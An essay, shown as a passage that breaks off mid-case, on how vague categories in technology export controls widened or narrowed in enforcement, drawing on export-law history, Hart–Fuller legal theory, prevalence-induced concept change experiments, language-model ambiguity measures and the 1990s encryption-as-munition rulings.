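# How vague legal categories in technology controls widened or narrowed in enforcement, and what that suggests for bans on AI capabilities

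## How technology controls define what they cover

Technology controls are laws that restrict who may make, own, sell or export certain goods, software and technical knowledge. Governments apply them to rifles, missile parts, lasers, computer chips, laboratory equipment and source code. Every such law needs a category to define what it covers. Examples include "munition" for items of a military character, "dual-use" for items with both civilian and military uses, and "weapon of mass destruction" for weapons that criminal law punishes especially severely.

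What a category covers in practice can change after it is adopted. For example, US officials once treated encryption software as a munition and later moved most of it to the dual-use list. Any such change is called drift, whether it widens the category to cover more things or narrows it to cover fewer.

Legislators have begun to define AI systems by what the systems can do, and some have proposed banning particular capabilities. Anyone drafting such a ban faces the questions of whether older technology controls give reason to expect that officials will widen, narrow or leave unchanged a capability category when they apply it, and which wording and procedures kept earlier categories close to their original scope.

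### Who writes the rules and who applies them

The modern era of American export controls began in 1940, when Congress authorized the president to control exports of military equipment. Congress added civilian goods in 1942 and set up a comprehensive peacetime system in 1949, as Fergusson, Kerr and Casey recount in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), a guide from Congress's research service. Two departments now keep the main control lists, which name the goods, software and technology that need a licence to export. The State Department's US Munitions List covers military items. The Commerce Control List, kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, covers dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones. The law also counts some releases of technology inside the United States as exports. An engineer in Ohio who shows controlled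 source code to a foreign colleague may be making a "deemed export", because the law treats the release as a shipment to the colleague's country.

The law behind the U.S. munitions list offers no independent test of what a munition is. Section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, lets the president designate items as "defense articles", and the designated items make up the list. In practice, the State Department makes the designations with the Defense Department's agreement, under regulations reproduced by the legal database Lexaris. Anyone who willfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, so officials determine the scope of a serious crime when they decide what to list.

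Many entries on the Commerce list come from international agreements. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement to control the same conventional arms and dual-use goods, and it had 42 participating states according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). It replaced CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies had coordinated their embargo of the Soviet bloc. According to the WTO, an Experts Group works on the lists and a plenary meeting makes the decisions. Governments then copy the results into their own law. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* marks each entry from an international regime with a code letter, such as W for Wassenaar. Three other regimes cover chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and nuclear supplies.

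The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so any participating state can block a change. Russia, a participant, vetoed several additions in 2025. A growing number of states and the EU then adopted controls on the disputed items anyway, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

No agency keeps a list of what a criminal statute covers. The legislature writes a definition into the offence, prosecutors choose which conduct to charge under it, and judges and juries decide whether the conduct fits. One federal offence concerns only the variola virus, which causes smallpox, while the federal definition of a weapon of mass destruction is far broader. An exporter who is unsure whether a control list covers an item can ask the State Department for a ruling in advance, but a defendant may first learn how the government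 reads a criminal statute from the indictment.

### Ways of defining a controlled thing

Drafters have six main devices, and most real rules combine several.

| The definition turns on | Example |
|---|---|
| Type: the kind of thing it is | Parachutes, which have an entry on the Wassenaar lists |
| Effect: the harm it causes or could cause | A weapon meant to kill by releasing poison |
| Capability: what it is able to do | An article that performs as well as one on the munitions list |
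| Threshold: a numerical limit | A rocket that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres |
| End use: what someone will do with it | Unlisted software bound for a nuclear weapons programme |
| End user: who will receive it | Goods for a firm on the Entity List, Commerce's register of foreign companies it considers security risks |

The rocket is defined by a capability threshold, and two engineers calculating its payload and range should get the same answer. The State Department's general test for munitions, in the eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, leaves much more to judgement. An article may qualify if it meets the criteria on the list or has "equivalent performance capabilities" to something there. Officials are also to add any article that gives "a critical military or intelligence advantage such that it warrants control". This is close to an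 effect-based definition, and it is partly circular, since the test for control is whether the advantage is great enough to warrant control.

Under the same policy, the buyer's intended use is not by itself a factor, so a defense article remains one even when a hospital buys it. Commerce's rules, by contrast, often depend on the end use or end user. A catch-all clause requires a licence for unlisted items because of who will use them or for what. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), relies heavily on both tests. An exporter needs a licence on learning that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply "a significant volume of computing power" to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Two identical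 chips can therefore have different legal status because of who the data centre's customers are. The rule expressly excludes the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies run.

### Three routes of drift

The plainest way to widen or narrow a control is to amend its list, since anyone can compare the old version with the new one. In December 2025 the Wassenaar states narrowed their lists by removing certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems, having concluded that these no longer had military significance. The European Commission widened the EU's dual-use list in September 2026, adding some chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

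Reinterpretation changes how officials or courts read a rule without changing its words. Export control lists leave plenty of room for it. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI points to two phrases that largely determine what the controls cover. Software is covered if it is "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and technology is covered only if it is "required" for the item's controlled performance. States differ over how strictly to apply the software test, so a single government could presumably change its own reading over time. Under the State Department's regulations, the scope of the munitions list "shall be changed only by amendments". But when the department has ruled that a product belongs under another agency's control, a later ruling can supersede the first and move the product to a different regime without any change to the list.

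Enforcers can also narrow a category by not enforcing it. In January 2025 Commerce published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the rule. The worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, until Commerce removed the text in November 2026.

Finally, a control's coverage can change because technology changes while the text stays the same. Wassenaar defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of a product, and its examples of technical data include blueprints, formulae, tables and "models". Brockmann thinks this could conceivably cover AI algorithms, training data and fully trained models, though he notes that the question might have sounded foreign ten years ago. Numerical limits can also come to cover more, since a speed that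 only a supercomputer reaches in one decade may be ordinary in the next. In other cases new technology narrows a category, because a list that names kinds of equipment will miss a new kind that does the same job.

These routes should be considered separately because they provide different evidence about the original wording. When a legislature openly widens a ban, it makes a new decision, and the old definition may have worked well until then. The change has a date and known authors, opponents can argue against it beforehand, and people can usually adjust before it binds them. When an enforcer widens a ban by rereading it, the ban may cover things the legislature never voted to include, and the body that gains from the wider reading is often the one that brings the cases. Reinterpretation is therefore better evidence of a weak definition, although some rereadings are faithful to what the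 legislature wanted and some amendments only ratify what officials were already doing.

This contrast is less clear in export control, because agencies make most of the amendments. Commerce's chip rule of November 2026 took effect on the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards. The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to one of its licence requirements. Britain changed its lists more slowly that autumn. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) set out the proposed amendments on 23 October. Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, to take effect on 1 December subject to parliamentary procedure, according to the updated text in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

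American law also keeps much of this activity out of court. With two exceptions, Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts Commerce's export control functions from the general statute on rulemaking and judicial review. A former official told Export Compliance Daily for *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) that the State Department has long regarded its own export rules as exempt. Section 38 bars courts from reviewing the decision to designate an item as a defense article. It also makes the munitions list procedurally easier to widen than to narrow, because the president must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an item but not before adding one.

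Officials arguably need this freedom, because a legislature that had to vote on every laser and sensor would always be behind the technology, and some of the reasons for a control are secret. In its recommendation 91-2, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, accepted that exports are a sensitive area and that court review should burden foreign policy as little as possible. But it concluded that Commerce's exemption was unnecessary and that Congress should repeal it. Congress included an exemption again when it rewrote the statute in 2018.

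### Measuring drift

One can count the items a category covers, the charges prosecutors bring under it, or the licences exporters must seek, but each count has a different flaw.

Counting the items on a control list means comparing its successive versions, which reveals little besides amendments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists new restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip among the year's achievements, but no entry in its table of regulatory changes names the chip. Commerce can impose a licence requirement that does not appear in the published lists by sending a company a private notice called an is-informed letter.

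Licence figures record what exporters actually had to do, but they also change for reasons unrelated to scope. Between 2010 and 2018, the State Department's yearly caseload fell by 56.2 percent while Commerce's rose by 54.6 percent, mainly because the government had moved many parts and components from one list to the other. Someone who saw only one department's figures would report a dramatic narrowing or widening, depending on the department. The combined total fell from 104,133 to 71,294, which Fergusson and colleagues attribute partly to a new exception that let some exports to low-risk countries go without a licence. A later transfer of certain firearms added to Commerce's workload again, according to a congressional audit described in *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

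Staffing can have the same effect. Commerce processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, about a fifth fewer than the nearly 38,000 that Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports for fiscal 2023, but nothing suggests that a fifth of the controlled goods had become free to export. In a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, linked the slowdown to staff losses and cited reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, might be adding to it by stalling applications. The bureau blamed a 43-day government shutdown for slowing its reviews. Warren opposes the administration and the bureau was defending its own record, but on either account the number reflects the office's output and is very weak evidence of the law's reach.

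Totals of charges and convictions also mix unlike cases. The bureau reported 162 indictments in 2025, up from 112 in 2024, and 65 convictions in fiscal 2025. Those convictions include one for conspiracy to distribute heroin and fentanyl and another for running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Both came out of export investigations, but we can't learn anything from either about the meaning of "dual-use". There is also no reliable total across agencies. A coordination centre that President Obama created in 2010 was supposed to track enforcement statistics for the whole government, but Fergusson and colleagues could not establish how far it had done so.

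Famous cases are worse evidence than any of these counts, and they dominate the literature. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only one evasion in CoCom's 45 years drew a strong American response. Toshiba's machinery arm and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg had sold machine tools that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarines. Other diversions that directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design drew far less reaction. Galeev and Sastry attribute the severity partly to American anxiety about Japanese competition and partly to the sellers' brazenness. A reader who knew only the Toshiba case would badly misjudge how CoCom's rules worked in an ordinary year. Modern enforcement figures are lopsided too. In fiscal 2025 the bureau sent 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative actions, and one company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for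 $95 million of the roughly $108 million in civil penalties.

Published accounts of how categories drift are probably biased towards cases of widening. Someone caught by a new reading has a reason to sue or call a journalist, while an exporter freed by one has every reason to keep quiet. Hardly anyone writes about a definition that officials still apply as they always have. The removal of underwater lights from the Wassenaar lists in 2025, for example, got one line in a chair's statement. A fair estimate of how often categories drift has to include such quiet removals and the entries that never changed, so complete lists and long runs of figures are worth using despite their faults.

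## Legal theory and experiments on how categories stretch

Published cases may lean towards widening, so it helps to have reasons beyond the cases themselves for expecting categories to widen or narrow. Legal philosophers, economists and political scientists have offered several, mostly for rules about things like parks, speed limits and pensions. Psychologists have tested parts of these theories on students, lawyers and online volunteers, and researchers have recently begun giving language models the same kind of task.

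### The core and the edge of a word

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* about a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart said general words have an "open texture", meaning that competent speakers agree on a core of cases but not on those at the edge. Hart thought drafters couldn't remove this uncertainty entirely, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined. The rule's wording doesn't settle whether an electric toy car is allowed, so an official has to choose between a quiet park and the children's fun.

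On Hart's view, a category's coverage should change in borderline cases and stay the same in clear ones. New inventions matter because they tend to be borderline cases. A trained AI model, for example, is a borderline case of the word "models" in Wassenaar's description of technical data. Open texture doesn't favour widening over narrowing, since the official at the gate can either admit the toy car or turn it away.

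Fuller asked what Hart would do with a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller thought the park should obviously allow it because a truck on a pedestal endangers nobody. If officials reason as Fuller believed, they can narrow a rule by exempting even a core case, or widen it to reach a harm its words miss. Much then depends on how broadly they state the rule's purpose. If the purpose is to keep walkers safe, many parked vehicles would be exempt. A purpose as broad as protecting national security could justify adding almost anything to a control list.

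### Deciding now or deciding later

Louis Kaplow, a Harvard economist and lawyer, asked in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) when it is worth settling a law's content in advance. A 55-mile-per-hour speed limit is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because drivers know before they set out what the law forbids, while a ban on "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what counted as excessive. Rules take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to use because every driver, adviser and judge has to work out what the law requires.

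Suppose a rule costs an extra amount D to draft and saves an amount s on each of n occasions when someone needs to know what the law requires. In this stripped-down version of Kaplow's argument, the rule is worth writing when

n × s > D.

If a precise rule costs $1 million more to draft than a standard and saves $500 each time it is applied, it pays for itself after 2,000 uses. US export agencies handle tens of thousands of licence cases a year, so detailed lists make sense there. A standard is better suited to a weapon that nobody has built and that might come before a court once in twenty years.

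Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. A long, detailed rule takes more work to write, but it can match the harm as closely as a judge would. Rules therefore don't have to cover too much or too little, as people often complain they do.

Kaplow's comparison concerns costs and information, so it doesn't predict whether categories will generally widen or narrow, but it helps identify where their coverage will change. A rule's wording keeps roughly the same coverage until someone amends it, although the world it applies to may change. The people who apply a standard decide what it covers. If they publish their decisions and follow them, the standard gradually becomes something like a rule. If they decide in private and aren't bound by earlier decisions, its coverage can widen or narrow, and an enforcer who would gain from a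 wide reading is free to adopt one.

### Laws that lose force and laws put to new uses

Political scientists have studied the same problem over decades. Jacob Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) examined how American social programmes came to protect people less even where Congress had not changed their basic structure. A minimum wage fixed in dollars, for example, protects workers less each year if prices rise and nobody updates the figure. Hacker called this "policy drift", a narrower use of "drift" than any change in coverage. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) discussed it alongside "conversion", in which people redirect an existing institution to new ends. For example, Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 against business monopolies, and within two decades federal courts were applying it to labour unions.

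Hacker expected policy drift where opponents can block formal amendments and officials have little discretion to adapt the policy themselves. Conversion is more likely where amendment is just as hard but officials have more discretion. By this reasoning, Wassenaar's consensus rule makes its lists prone to policy drift, while the broad powers of American export agencies leave more room for conversion.

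Policy drift can either narrow or widen technology controls, since new inventions tend to reduce what a list of equipment covers and increase what a fixed performance limit covers. Conversion usually widens a category because officials who adopt a new purpose gain new targets, but they may also stop pursuing old targets that no longer interest them.

*Purposes in Law and in Life* (Almeida 2022) reports experimental work in which people tended to identify a law's purpose with the practice it currently serves, and not with what its drafters intended or what morality would recommend. If officials think the same way, appealing to a converted law's purpose could entrench the conversion once it has lasted long enough, instead of pulling the law back towards its origins.

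### Text against purpose

Hart and Fuller disagreed partly about how people actually apply rules, and Struchiner, Hannikainen and colleagues tested this in four studies. They first asked 272 volunteers about a restaurant that had banned dogs after one ran about, jumped and barked. Of the volunteers, 97 percent thought that a misbehaving dog broke the rule, 48 percent thought that a guide dog did, and 7 percent thought that a goldfish did.

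In the next study, 200 volunteers judged cases under four rules, including the ban on vehicles in the park. The researchers varied separately whether someone had broken the words of the rule and whether they had defeated its purpose. If a household bans shoes to keep the house clean, a visitor in spotless new shoes breaks only the words, while a visitor with muddy bare feet defeats only the purpose. Participants had an estimated 62 percent chance of finding a violation when someone had broken only the words, and a 22 percent chance when someone had defeated only the purpose.

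The words therefore mattered more than purpose, as Hart would have hoped, but purpose sometimes overrode them. When someone had broken a rule's wording but not its purpose, participants let them off 38 percent of the time, and they applied the rule 22 percent of the time to someone who had broken only its purpose. So in this study, purpose narrowed rules more often than it widened them.

That pattern depended on how the researchers asked. With 24 borderline cases and 175 new volunteers, each answering only one kind of question, judgements about rule-breaking correlated about as strongly with blame (0.61) as with the text (0.55). A final study of 364 people used clear cases again. On a seven-point scale, participants who were not also asked about blame gave almost the same rating to cases that broke only the rule's words (3.46) and cases that defeated only its purpose (3.54). Asking about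 blame as well raised the first rating to 4.58 and barely changed the second, at 3.45. The researchers' explanation is that people who have already had a chance to express disapproval take the question about the rule to be about something else. If that holds for officials, an agency could keep its staff closer to the text by having them record separately whether an item is dangerous and whether the list covers it.

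These were volunteers recruited largely through social media, and many had no legal training. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) addresses part of that weakness with a much larger set of studies, which had 5,794 participants in total and included a survey experiment in 15 countries. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one scenario, in which a law punished any driver whose breath showed a trace of alcohol. Some participants judged a driver who had used mouthwash, which violated the law's wording but not its purpose, and others judged a driver who had taken ecstasy, which violated its purpose but not its wording. Participants generally followed the wording, though by margins that varied a good deal between countries. Legal experts followed it more closely than laypeople did and were more inclined to set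 aside their moral views of the act.

The project also tested why people might favour the text. In a two-player game, participants who had an incentive to match a partner's answer but couldn't communicate relied more on literal meaning, because it was an obvious choice for both players. This is encouraging for rules that many strangers must apply independently, such as a published control list. It is less encouraging when an agency settles a rule's meaning privately with one company at a time, since the two sides can agree on almost any reading.

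Instructions to read a law literally can also help. Ori Katz, of Bar Ilan University, tested 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners and found that sympathy for one of the parties swayed them less when they were told to follow the law's plain meaning than when they were told to consider the legislature's intention or good policy. Telling people to read literally doesn't remove borderline cases, however. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* describes an experiment in which people saw pairs of possible vehicles and were asked which was the better example of a vehicle, the worse violation of the park sign or the bigger nuisance. Both the sign's wording and the intention behind it influenced the judgements about violations.

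### When instances become rare

Experiments on text and purpose capture a judgement at one moment, so they don't show how judgements drift. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) changed people's judgements in less than an hour of simple decisions by making the things people were looking for scarcer.

In their basic experiment, students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For the first 200 dots, half came from the blue end of the range. The researchers then cut that share in steps to 6 percent for some students and kept it at half for the others. As blue dots became rare, the first group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other group's judgments did not change.

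| What participants judged | Number | What the researchers changed | The category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue dots | 21 | Cut the blue share from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| Blue dots | 39 | Made a similar cut, with a warning | Widened |
| Blue dots | 91 | Made the cut, and asked or paid some to stay consistent | Widened in every group |
| Blue dots | 37 | Made the cut gradually or suddenly | Widened about equally |
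| Blue dots | 22 | Raised the blue share from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| Threatening faces | 48 | Cut the threatening share from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| Unethical research proposals | 84 | Cut the unethical share from 33% to 4% | Widened |

Students were warned at the start that blue dots would become less common. In the experiment with payments, some students were told to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again, and others were given the same instruction and promised $10 if they were among the five most consistent. With the instruction alone, the estimated shift was if anything somewhat larger than with no instruction. With the prize added, it was about 30 percent smaller than with no instruction. A chance at $10 is a weak incentive compared with the risk of losing a lawsuit, so the experiment provides little evidence of what a serious penalty would do.

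The experiment with research proposals comes closest to a regulator's work. Participants played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. One ambiguous proposal involved giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would really cause it. Separate raters had already scored the proposals, so the researchers could compare proposals of similar acceptability. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

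All the participants were Harvard students, and no sample exceeded 91. Others have since replicated the colour result, including twice in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*. That paper also reports changes in how similar the colours seemed to people when nobody had asked them to categorise anything.

The main complication is that feedback can make people narrow a category as examples become rare, rather than widen it. Airport screeners and radiologists miss more targets when targets are rare, which is a form of narrowing. Levari had found the opposite, and Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) set out to explain why in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. Online volunteers sorted coloured dots as the share of blue dots fell from 50 to 10 percent, both with and without being told after each answer whether it was right. Among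 the 51 people analysed, the category of blue widened without feedback and narrowed with it. A second experiment, with 48 people and a range of bumpy and rounded shapes, also found narrowing with feedback. Without feedback, the category widened only among people who hadn't already done the feedback round.

Lyu and colleagues think people correct themselves differently depending on whether they get feedback. Without it, people notice that they keep answering "no", suspect that they have become too strict, and loosen up. With it, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, and tighten up. This account is plausible but can't explain every result. In work the paper cites, fingerprint examiners narrowed their category with feedback but moved in neither direction without it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, also found narrowing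 with feedback but only a weak, statistically uncertain widening without it. The researchers found no sign that expertise made a difference, though they admit that their measure of it was crude.

The widening may also be less universal than the seven original experiments suggest. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* reviews studies that found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's. It also describes an experiment in which the rare category's members covered a wider range as they became scarcer, which reduced or removed the effect. This fits the theory that people judge each item against the others they have seen recently. An ambiguous dot looks bluer when few other dots are blue, but less so if those few are extremely blue.

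Albrecht and Spektor then trained a small neural network on similar sequences, and it narrowed the rare category. In tests where one category was scarce, the network recognised only 61 percent of that category's members but essentially all members of the common one. It had learned from correct labels, so its behaviour resembles that of Lyu's volunteers who received feedback. Favouring the more common answer can reduce a classifier's total errors, so an agency that automated its screening with a classifier that simply minimises errors might narrow its categories without anyone deciding to.

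### Language models as readers of rules

Researchers can give a language model hundreds of invented cases in an afternoon, so models offer a quick way to look for the limits of a rule before anyone enacts it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, score a policy by how much its readers disagree about particular cases. Each reader says whether the policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. One answer doesn't determine the other. For example, a ban on using AI for homework doesn't prohibit a student from using AI to quiz herself, but it doesn't clearly permit it either.

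The answers combine into an average x between 0 and 1, where 1 means that every reader thinks the policy allows the case. The disagreement score for the case is

d = 4x(1 − x).

A case scores 0 if all readers confidently agree and 1 if they split evenly. If nine readers in ten would allow the case, it scores 0.36. The policy's score is the average across all cases. In the automated version, one language model invents hard cases and describes a range of stakeholders, and another answers as each stakeholder would.

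The automated scores for a set of university speech policies correlated substantially with human readers' scores. The method also identified policies that sounded decisive but divided people in practice, which models failed to detect when prompted directly about a text's ambiguity. Dong and colleagues had expected vague statements to win wider support by postponing arguments about detail, but found no such relationship in two large public discussions. This is weak evidence against the idea that agreement requires vagueness, since the participants were members of the public weighing opinions online, not legislators trading votes.

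The same paper describes two other results from 2026. Clifford and colleagues found that different models applying the same "constitution", a list of principles for an AI system to follow, agreed only 73 percent of the time. Hall and Paschal had a model score the clarity of contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and the scores helped predict which contracts traders would later dispute. The scores reached about 0.75 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This evidence is unusually useful because the disputes arose naturally among people with money at stake.

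Ambiguity of this kind can be partly reduced. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests two remedies borrowed from American law. One instructs models to follow principles of interpretation like those judges use, and the other repeatedly rewrites a rule so that models apply it more consistently. Both reduced disagreement in the paper's experiments, though it claims only "initial promise" for them. Even if every model agrees on how to apply a rewritten rule, the rule may cover something different from what the legislature intended.

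Some judges already consult language models. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes Judge Kevin Newsom asking ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping", which can refer to decorating, maintaining or reshaping land. The paper warns that a model may give only one reading of a contested word and so hide the disagreement over its meaning. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of language research, reports that leading models track human judgements about legal terms to some extent but can still give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions.

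None of this work measures drift directly. Disagreement at one moment shows where the interpretation of a rule could change, but not whether it will or in which direction. If thousands of officials relied on the same model, their disagreement might disappear even though the word was as vague as before, and a software update could then change all their readings at once.

### From the laboratory to an agency

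The students in Levari's experiment saw each dot for half a second and had nothing to consult, whereas licensing officers have written entries, old rulings, colleagues and lawyers. These ought to steady the officers' judgement, particularly if they can still see clear examples in the files after such cases have stopped arriving. But people in the ethics-board experiment could read at their own pace, and their category still widened.

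Feedback is harder to assess, because an agency gets some, but not after each answer as Lyu's volunteers did. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake identity documents, notes that answer-by-answer feedback is impossible in real security work, because nobody would need the screener if someone already knew the truth. Lyu and colleagues make the same point and say that the effects of delayed or partial feedback are unknown. An export agency's feedback is also lopsided. Companies complain when a control seems too wide, which should encourage narrowing, but courts are barred from reviewing munitions designations, so companies lose one of their strongest ways of complaining. Missed items usually go unseen, but when one surfaces, as in the Toshiba affair, the political reaction can be fierce enough to push officials towards widening.

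Agencies also have motives that the students lacked. An office whose targets are disappearing may look for new ones to protect its budget, and an understaffed office may read its rules narrowly to reduce its backlog. From outside, either response would look much like a change in perception. American prosecutions of pipe bombs as weapons of mass destruction would match the blue-dot experiment only if prosecutors had once handled many cases involving more serious weapons and then handled fewer.

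Lyu and colleagues suggest slipping cases with known answers into the workload of doctors who read medical scans, to check and steady their judgement. A licensing office could similarly reuse old borderline applications to test directly whether a category has shifted. If officers in 2030 demanded licences for products that their predecessors had cleared under the same wording, the office would know that the category had widened without waiting for a lawsuit.

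## Encryption as a munition: rules, agency rulings and lawsuits

Nobody ran such a test on encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. But American officials left decades of rules and letters about it, and lawsuits in the 1990s made them defend those rules in court. For years the controls reached more civilian uses while their wording barely changed, then they narrowed sharply between 1996 and 2000.

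### Civilian uses of a military category

Encryption joined the munitions list in 1954, when almost all cipher equipment went to governments and their armed forces. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, write that officials listed every kind of cipher equipment, regardless of its function or intended user. The list therefore included some crude civilian devices, such as insecure voice scramblers, that had very little to do with military ciphers. This extra breadth did little harm because there were so few civilian users.

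In 1994, Category XIII(b)(1) covered cryptographic systems, equipment, components and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information or information systems" (quoted by Judge Patel in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, 1996). The definition was based on capability, set no minimum strength and didn't mention who would use the item, so it covered a program for locking a diary as well as a general's cipher machine.

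Civilians began to want encryption in the 1970s. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), developed at IBM, to protect its own sensitive but unclassified information. Academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key, and later made online commerce possible. Banks needed encryption for their networks of cash machines, and companies needed it for linked computers that had to identify one another without human help. Each new use kept information secret, so it fell under the munitions entry without anyone deciding that it should.

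Officials exempted the encryption in cash machines and in some mass-market software, and created a quick procedure for moving other mass-market programs to Commerce's list. But they struggled to draw a general line between military and civilian encryption. Diffie and Landau compare this with sorting guns by calibre, which works tolerably well because hunters don't need artillery. A bank moving a billion dollars, however, needs a cipher as strong as the one a government needs for a top-secret message.

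The munitions label made encryption products harder to sell abroad. An exporter needed an individual licence that named the product and the customer, and approval could take weeks or months. Companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer was. Munitions law, unlike dual-use law, also made no allowance for foreign supply, so officials could refuse a licence even when the buyer could easily get the same product from another country.

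The government's purpose was broader than the category's title, "Auxiliary Military Equipment", suggests. In the appeal ruling *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher (1999) quoted a senior State Department official who said that encryption helps foreign intelligence targets hide information from the United States. Given that purpose, civilian software was a reasonable target if foreign governments or terrorists could use it too, so officials who applied the entry to such software weren't necessarily stretching its meaning.

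The government had a weaker legal case for controlling research. The munitions rules also control "technical data", broadly the information needed to design, make or operate a listed item. In 1978 a federal appeals court reviewed a conviction over a manufacturing technique with uses in missile parts, and it read the term to cover only data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the list. Yet in 1980 the State Department's licensing office warned that people needed its approval before disclosing cryptographic technical data to foreigners, even in informal discussions. Between 1978 and 1984 the Justice Department's own lawyers concluded three times that the rules violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech when applied to academic and scientific speech. In December 1984 the licensing office indicated that it would follow the court's narrower reading.

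### The book and the disk

In February 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer in San Diego, tested the line between publishing code and exporting it by asking the State Department whether the munitions rules covered Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*. The book prints the source code (the program text that programmers write) for several ciphers. The director of the department's Office of Defense Trade Controls replied on 2 March that the book was outside the department's jurisdiction because it was in the public domain (Robinson, 1994). He added that the ruling did not cover two disks of source code that readers could get from Schneier.

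A week later Karn submitted a disk of his own containing the code printed in the book. This time the office also consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. On 11 May Robinson (1994) ruled that the disk was a defense article under Category XIII(b)(1), so Karn would need a licence to export it.

Robinson explained that the disk didn't exactly reproduce the book. Each program had its own file, ready for easy compiling, and thousands of lines of usable code were "an added value" to anyone who wanted to build encryption into a product. He was right about the practical difference, since a reader of the book would have to type or scan the listings and correct the mistakes before running anything. But the entry covered software capable of keeping secrets, and source code can't do that until somebody compiles it, whether it starts on paper or on a disk.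 In effect, Robinson had based his ruling on how much work it took to turn the code into a working program.

The disk's contents also show that the entry made little distinction between strong and weak ciphers. The disk included the Vigenère cipher, a pencil-and-paper method from the sixteenth century, and Enigma, which Allied codebreakers defeated in the Second World War. Robinson noted that some of the disk's algorithms would not be exportable inside a product, which implies that others would have been, but he ruled on the disk as a whole.

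In *Appeal of Commodity Classification*, Karn argued that the disk and the book contained the same information for all practical purposes. Two higher-ranking officials rejected his appeals, the second in June 1995, fifteen months after he submitted the disk. In court, the government said it treated the two differently because the public-domain exemption applied only to technical data. It regarded encryption software as a defense article, so publishing the code did not free the software from control.

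### Three years to classify a paper

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he noticed that the munitions rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. A one-way hash function turns a message into a string of fixed length, and nobody can recover the message from the string. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd because anyone could build an encryption system out of a hash function, and he wrote a short program called Snuffle to show how. The code he submitted to the State Department left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything on its own.

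In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, asked whether the rules covered his two Snuffle programs and an academic paper describing the method. In August the licensing office ruled that Snuffle was a defense article, describing it as a stand-alone algorithm, not part of a finished software product. It added that a commercial product containing Snuffle might fall outside the State Department's control, which means the rule for a student's incomplete demonstration may have been stricter than the rule for a finished product.

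Bernstein couldn't tell whether the ruling covered his paper, so in July 1993 he submitted five items separately: the paper, the two programs and two explanations in English. In October the U.S. Department of State (1993) replied that all five needed licences and described them as containing cryptographic source code.

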